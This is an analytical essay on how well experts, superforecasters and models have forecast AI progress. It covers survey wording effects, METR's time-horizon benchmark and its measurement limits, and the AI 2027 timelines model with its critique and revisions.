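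The same experts gave higher probabilities when asked about AI's effect on society. They used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average they gave a 24 per cent chance that AI would reach level 9 by 2040 and an 11 per cent chance that it would reach level 10. That makes a 35 per cent chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, which would count as transformative AI. Their AGI answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, but the two figures can both be right because transformative AI need not be AGI. The 35 per cent is also an average, which a minority with very high estimates can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians.

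When the institute launched the panel, *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance to slow progress. A reader who compared this with the full report objected that the summary had misreported the experts' answers.

Near-term questions leave less room for such disputes. In the spring 2026 survey, panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that any AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Todd, AI reached three hours in April, so the panellists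 were probably working from an outdated figure.

The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months, but taking until 2030 to get from there to eight hours means doubling less than once every two years. The panel as a whole therefore seems to have expected fast progress until December and then a sharp slowdown, though no single expert need have held both views. Superforecasters, who had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022, expected eight hours by 2028.

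Forecasts from a survey in late 2025 had already shown a larger error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The jump looks more modest when counted in problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15, while the four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three between them.

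### How wording moves the date

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave even odds of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The date was 2047 in the 2023 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, puts the change from 2022 at 13 years.

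ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues for the second survey, up from two for the first, so part of the change may reflect a different mix of respondents.

The date also depends on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance for a fixed number of years ahead. Both groups were asked for the same belief, but *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that their answers were very different. The first group's median wait for a 50 per cent chance was 20 years. The second group gave only a 30 per cent chance for 20 years ahead, and reached 50 per cent at 40 years. The form of the question therefore moved the date by about two decades, more than all the news of 2022 and 2023 did.

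Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast even more. The combined forecast for automating all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the one for all tasks. It should be no later, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. When respondents named a year by which all occupations had a 50 per cent chance of being automated, the median wait was 70 years. The mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

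Adamczewski merged the answers about tasks and occupations and took medians instead of averaging probabilities. This gave a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. The same survey can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. The middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent. Many respondents put the chance that machines will be able to do all jobs by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100 per cent, so a middle figure represents few respondents' views. He recommends reporting a range of years and never the median alone.

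Researchers who answer 20 or 40 years depending on the wording probably had no settled date in mind before the survey. Changes between surveys are more informative because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. The 13-year shift is decent evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress, even though the 2047 date doesn't reliably show when they thought the machines would arrive.

### A Millennium Prize problem in 2026

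AI Impacts also asks in its surveys when AI will solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 estimate as 27 years, or about 2050. The next survey was conducted in December 2024 and published in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its median for this question was about 2054, slightly later than before, although the report's subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought".

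OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, only 21 months after the survey. A median of 2054 does not rule out 2026, so the probability it implies for an early solution matters. If the chance is the same every year, even odds by 2054 imply about a 4 per cent chance within 21 months. The expert panel was split on a similar question in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. Spread evenly, these come to about 10 and 2 per cent a year. The optimists deserve four to five times as much credit, but even 10 per cent a year would not have led anyone to expect a solution in 2026.

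*Hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster's list of predictions with later comments on how they fared, had put solving the year's hardest Olympiad problem at the low end of what AI would do. In July several systems solved all six problems. But progress was uneven, and the high-end predictions included AI making a text adventure game with ten hours of excellent play from a one-paragraph prompt, which it had not done when the forecaster checked.

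### Which groups came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared the predictions of several groups with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. He also counts the scenario *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. If events take up to three times as long as predicted, a six-month forecast is off by at most a year, but a ten-year forecast could be off by 20 years.

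Todd chose the questions and had answered most of them himself, either informally in March 2025 or as a member of the expert panel from that August. Many concerned benchmark scores, task lengths and company revenue, which were among the fastest-moving measures in AI, so they favour whoever expected the fastest change. Superforecasters thought the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected workers to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent.

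The scorecard includes some questions on which cautious forecasts did well. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. The superforecasters might have done better on a list with more questions about hiring, productivity or the spread of AI through ordinary firms.

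One crowd did well on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, most of them readers of its newsletter or followers on social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
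|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record to 24 per cent, while the survey was open. Even so, Todd's August 2025 forecast of 32 per cent for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the expert panel's forecasts. Most panellists therefore expected less from two years of progress than the newsletter's readers had expected from one.

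These readers overestimated one possible effect of AI, public concern about technology. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

### Misread trends and missing base rates

When forecasters had a series of past measurements, they mostly erred by trusting it too little. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. On benchmarks where AI still did badly, he also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as more like a rise from 10 to 12 than one from 10 to 20, which is the correct equivalent. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

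A trend forecast of when language models would match superforecasters supports this reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares models with people by their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. Models were improving by 0.016 a year, and extending that trend in a straight line had them matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026, the institute had reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done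 on newer questions.

Extending a trend would not have been enough to forecast revenue accurately. Many of the AI Digest's respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, starting from a figure that was some months old. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, tripling gives only $19.2 billion, whereas the companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

Forecasters learn from base rates to expect steep curves to flatten, and this is often a good habit. But participants in the 2022 tournament departed from trends in both directions, predicting too much improvement in hydrogen and too little in AI. Even their combined forecast did no better than a rule that made no such adjustments. Doubting a trend because it "seems too fast" has a poor record with AI, so a forecaster who departs from a measured trend should have a more specific reason.

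The mathematics results need a different explanation, because no data series led up to them. FrontierMath scores were rising, but nobody knew what score would go with the ability to solve a famous open problem. A base rate was available from Davidson's reference class, in which mathematicians resolved about 1 in 170 notable conjectures a year. Six Millennium problems were still open in 2024, so that rate implies about a 6 per cent chance of somebody solving one within 21 months, close to the 4 per cent implied by the surveyed researchers' median. But the rate was based on what people had achieved, so it would have been the same whether or not AI was about to become good at mathematics. Here the base rate did fail out of distribution, and following trends more closely would have helped only someone who also guessed the score needed.

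The same difficulty applies to the date of AGI. The expert panel's forecasts have been too slow on most benchmarks, so it is reasonable, up to a point, to move its 2050 date earlier. The experts have begun to adjust in this direction themselves. Over the nine months to spring 2026, those who answered both times raised their expected impact of AI by 2040 by 0.2 of a level on Silver's scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. How much further to move the date depends on how well benchmark scores indicate the ability to do whole jobs. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmarks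 reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about the date by decades.

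## METR's time horizons and the extension of one trend

METR expresses an AI's ability in hours of human work to make benchmark scores easier to relate to real jobs. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR computes a horizon

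*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them. AIs usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that checks the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it relies on an estimate instead. The AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve gives the AI's probability of success as

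p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 per cent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's early-2026 result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.2 hours.

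A 50 per cent horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

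### The trend and its speed-up

METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

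Some of this speed-up came from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. But the original tasks had also shown faster progress since 2024.

METR published another update in November 2026, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon was still doubling about every 110 days, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

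The choice of rate strongly affects forecasts. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 months |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 7-fold | 15 months |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold | 12 months |
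| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |
| November 2026 update | 110 days | 10-fold | 12 months |

Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between these rates in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. In March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, METR's November result is at the 80th percentile of her forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks. Extending the trend was a good idea, but the older rate was too slow.

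A forecaster who uses this trend to predict when AI will become transformative has to assume that the trend will continue, that an hour on METR's scale means the same thing for much longer tasks, and that AI will become transformative at some particular time horizon.

### Whether the growth will continue

METR compared several curves with its data from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than exponentially. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, and METR had seen no sign of a slowdown. Small changes in the data would therefore greatly change the predicted ceiling, so the data cannot be used to determine when growth will end.

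Explaining the speed-up could help predict whether it will last. Many people attribute it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation, because developers could then no longer expand it much faster than their whole budget. The November doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR found in January, but the difference could come from another change to METR's tasks rather than a slowdown. The January change to the tasks had moved the doubling time by a similar amount.

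Reinforcement learning had also led some people to expect faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly compelling arguments that it could produce an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had reached little more than two hours. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress had become somewhat faster but had involved no very large jumps. METR's estimates passed eight hours about six months later. Reinforcement learning did speed up progress, but the measured trend was a better guide to the pace than these arguments were.

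The same cause may have had less effect on other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks where answers are harder to check.

It is reasonable to expect time horizons to keep growing at roughly the recent rate for the next year. That growth has continued through several generations of models, and predictions of a slowdown have not yet come true. But the faster trend is less than three years old, and errors in trend forecasts grow quickly once the forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it.

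### Too few long tasks

Even a reliable trend is hard to follow once AIs can do nearly all the test tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. None was longer than 30 hours.

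By early 2026 this was already a serious limitation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

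With so few long tasks, the method of analysis also matters more. In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much different choices of method changed the results. It had just corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was scored as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its results. Under a steep logistic curve, failure on a very easy task is extremely unlikely, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

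The note also reports horizons calculated without the tasks whose text was publicly available, about 15 per cent of the total. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes because it had done unusually well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

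The human times are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80 per cent of individual attempts by its professionals were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of four. Many of the longest listed times are probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent reduction.

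*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a bias in the other direction. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average, so it may underestimate how long hard tasks take people. Including them raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

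This is reassuring for anyone who extends the trend, because a constant error in the horizon has a limited effect on forecast dates. At the recent growth rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts them by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length is more serious, since it changes the trend's slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, those tasks would have taken an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures, and true horizons would have grown faster than measured ones.

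### Equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's chart, an increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two really represent equal progress, using METR's results for 26 AIs on its 228 tasks.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of each task from which AIs had succeeded at it, and let the data determine how difficulty changed with human time. In a simplified version of their model, the log-odds that an AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t are

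α − β·f(log t)

Here α is the AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method uses a straight line for f. Nguyen and Fithian found that f was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were little harder for AIs than two-minute ones, so a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon through most of that interval. The rise from 3 minutes to 30 therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

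Their curve was better than METR's approach at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting. The improvement was greatest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including several from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that the horizons had grown exponentially, and they found that their estimates of the models' ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure progress in software work well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

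The labels matter a great deal for forecasting when AI will handle a month of work. Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason why longer tasks should continue the pattern found so far. The flat stretch they found covers a 15-fold range of human times, wider than the 10.4-fold gap between 16 hours and a working month. If the curve is also flat across that gap, AIs could cross all of it with a small gain in ability, but if it is unusually steep, the horizon could stall for years while ability keeps rising. Past horizons fit both possibilities equally well, so a forecast that wrongly extends the pattern would contain a structural error that more data on short tasks could not reveal.

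### Longer tasks and real work

METR has started to collect the missing data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November results, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. However, most of the human completion times are estimates, so the finding that AI can do a week of work depends partly on someone's judgement of what takes a week.

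Models did worse on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, since METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure a trend.

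METR had long warned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. The tasks come with complete instructions, and the people whose times were used as the human baseline were new to the material. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR also found that AI performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. Horizons in other fields had grown at similar exponential rates but from very different levels.

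AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, examined how its coding agents perform on tasks assigned by its researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. OpenAI's figures suggest a time horizon of a few hours at most at 50 per cent success, while METR's latest result is about a week.

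Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that horizons for real work at 80 per cent success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam inferred those estimates from the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, not from direct METR measurements. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look less capable than they are.

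Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work at OpenAI would stay about 18 months behind the benchmark, and a forecast would only need to be delayed by that much. If the slower growth continues, the delay will keep getting longer, and a forecast that extends METR's trend will overstate how fast the real-work horizon grows. Four months of data from one company cannot establish this, but they are good reason not to treat a week on METR's scale as a week of a researcher's job.

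### Which horizon would be transformative

A working month and a working year of about 2,000 hours are both convenient thresholds for transformative AI. At the recent rate, the time horizon would take 13 months to grow from the first to the second.

The required reliability matters even more. With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier example, an 80 per cent horizon is a tenth as long as a 50 per cent horizon, so requiring 80 per cent success adds about a year to the forecast. A 99 per cent horizon would be about 2,100 times shorter than a 50 per cent horizon. An AI with a 50 per cent horizon of a month would have a 99 per cent horizon of less than five minutes, and requiring 99 per cent success would add over three years. The 99 per cent figures rely on a part of the curve that fits poorly, and METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure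 them. Nobody knows how much reliability is necessary either, since people can easily check some kinds of work and discard the failures.

There may also be no time horizon that is sufficient. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If progress depends on those decisions, AI could pass a month or even a year on METR's scale without being able to run a research programme.

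AI might also have very large effects before it reaches any of these thresholds. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study, also from November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, this is happening while the longest measured horizon is about a week and people still direct the research. Whether a doubled pace leads to transformative AI depends on how quickly further progress becomes harder, which METR's horizons don't measure.

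## The AI 2027 timelines model, its critics and its revisions

Someone who extends METR's trend still has to decide how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project built that feedback into a model and published it in April 2025 with a scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

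### Two methods

The model estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, each chose a range for most of the inputs. A program then ran the calculation many times, drawing new values from those ranges each time.

The simpler method extrapolated the trend in METR's 80 per cent time horizon, starting from 15 minutes in 2025 with a first doubling time of about 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years, because METR's tasks are easier than real work in ways the horizon does not capture. Both gave a probability of roughly 40 per cent to exponential growth and about the same to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the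 one before. They then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the total because AI would help with the research.

The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI would match the best human score on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench. They then did a time-horizon calculation like the first method's, but stopped at tasks of roughly 100 hours. Finally, they estimated how long it would take to close each remaining gap between such tasks and an engineer's whole job, such as the need to work on much larger codebases. Their central guesses for these gaps added up to about two years, before allowing for faster research.

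### A curve that reaches infinity

In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. The first took 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. If the 45 months start in April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, whatever its starting level.

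This makes the other inputs matter much less. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a 15-minute horizon needs about 10 doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 16.3 to reach Lifland's. Without any speed-up from AI research, the times are:

| Growth | To a month and a half | To ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Superexponential | 29 months | 37 months |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80 but are only eight months apart on the superexponential curve. The starting level matters just as little on that curve. If the horizon began at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching ten years would take 36 more doublings, which would add over 13 years to the exponential forecast but eight months to the superexponential one. A Reddit user tried this starting level in the published simulation and found that the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The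 median moved to 2035, presumably because many of the runs used other curves.

A defender of the curve could reasonably answer that an AI with a nanosecond horizon would be much further from an infinite one, so it should take longer than 45 months to get there. But the forecast then depends mainly on how far from an infinite horizon the forecaster assumes current AI to be. Lifland and Jurkovic set that distance by assuming that each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. At 5 per cent the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15 per cent after 30. The original simulation varied most of its inputs but kept this one fixed.

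Early data could not have shown whether the curve was right, because the exponential and superexponential versions are close at first. After one year, they give horizons of 1.6 and 1.9 hours, respectively. After three years, they give 64 hours and about five working years.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. He had read the code as well as the description, and he mainly objected that the forecasters had little reason to choose this curve over any other.

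The forecasters gave several reasons to expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last. They argued that later doublings should be easier because a person who can do a week-long task needs few new skills to do a year-long one. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which can learn from far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The forecasters also cited the faster growth in horizons since 2024, but a one-off change to a faster exponential would explain that equally well. Finally, they argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

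He also ran the model backwards, which implied that AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent. Even the "exponential" version of the model grew faster than exponentially once the program added AI's help with research.

In the second method, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. They had to guess where the curve would level off, and when titotal estimated that level from the data instead, the scores appeared to have almost reached it already. The simulation used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves rather than dates from the fitted curve, though Lifland said the curve had informed their choices. titotal at first accused them of leaving this out of their write-up, then withdrew the accusation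 when he found the dates in a table.

A graph on the scenario's website was also wrong. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the graph's curve through METR's data, which people took for the model's prediction. Members of the project had shared versions of the graph as new results came in.

Finally, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, without endorsing any of them, and read off when each would reach the two thresholds.

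| Curve | Month and a half | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual speed-up | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the 2019–25 rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

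The two fastest curves have now failed, because no AI had an 80 per cent horizon of a month and a half by the middle of 2026. The slower curves were too low. METR's spring 2026 result was 3 hours and 6 minutes, whereas starting from 15 minutes a year earlier gives about 54 minutes at the 2019–25 rate and about two and a half hours at the 2024–25 rate. The plain exponential at the 2024–25 rate came closest, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

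### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid him $500 for finding mistakes, paid another critic, Peter Johnson, the same amount, and later published a full reply. They fixed the errors and made the improvements the two critics had suggested, along with a few of their own. These changes moved the time-horizon method's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. Correcting the mistakes titotal had identified accounted for nine months of the shift in the median. The poor results from running the model backwards came largely from a bug.

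They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon on their definition, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these would improve at all long tasks together.

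The first of these arguments gives a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but not the date that the forecast needed. The second is plausible, but it does not determine whether each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last or 2 per cent less. METR's tasks in 2025 were too short to settle this.

They also argued more broadly that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. Lifland had used both. His preferred version of the model gave a median of December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he had not found. It did, and the corrections support treating its output as one piece of evidence. They also show how imprecise that output was, since the median moved by 27 months without any new information about AI.

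### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its timelines model with the AI Futures Model. The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The model measures progress in effective compute, as Davidson's does. The forecaster uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the model calculates how quickly a company will reach that amount as AI takes over more of its research. Its forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mostly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

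The forecast dates soon moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After seeing METR's revised data and results for new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

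Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The project attributes this change to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". So a sizeable part of the shift in his forecast came from a general impression of one model, though he could not have determined the right threshold from METR's measurements either.

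### Coding uplift

By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

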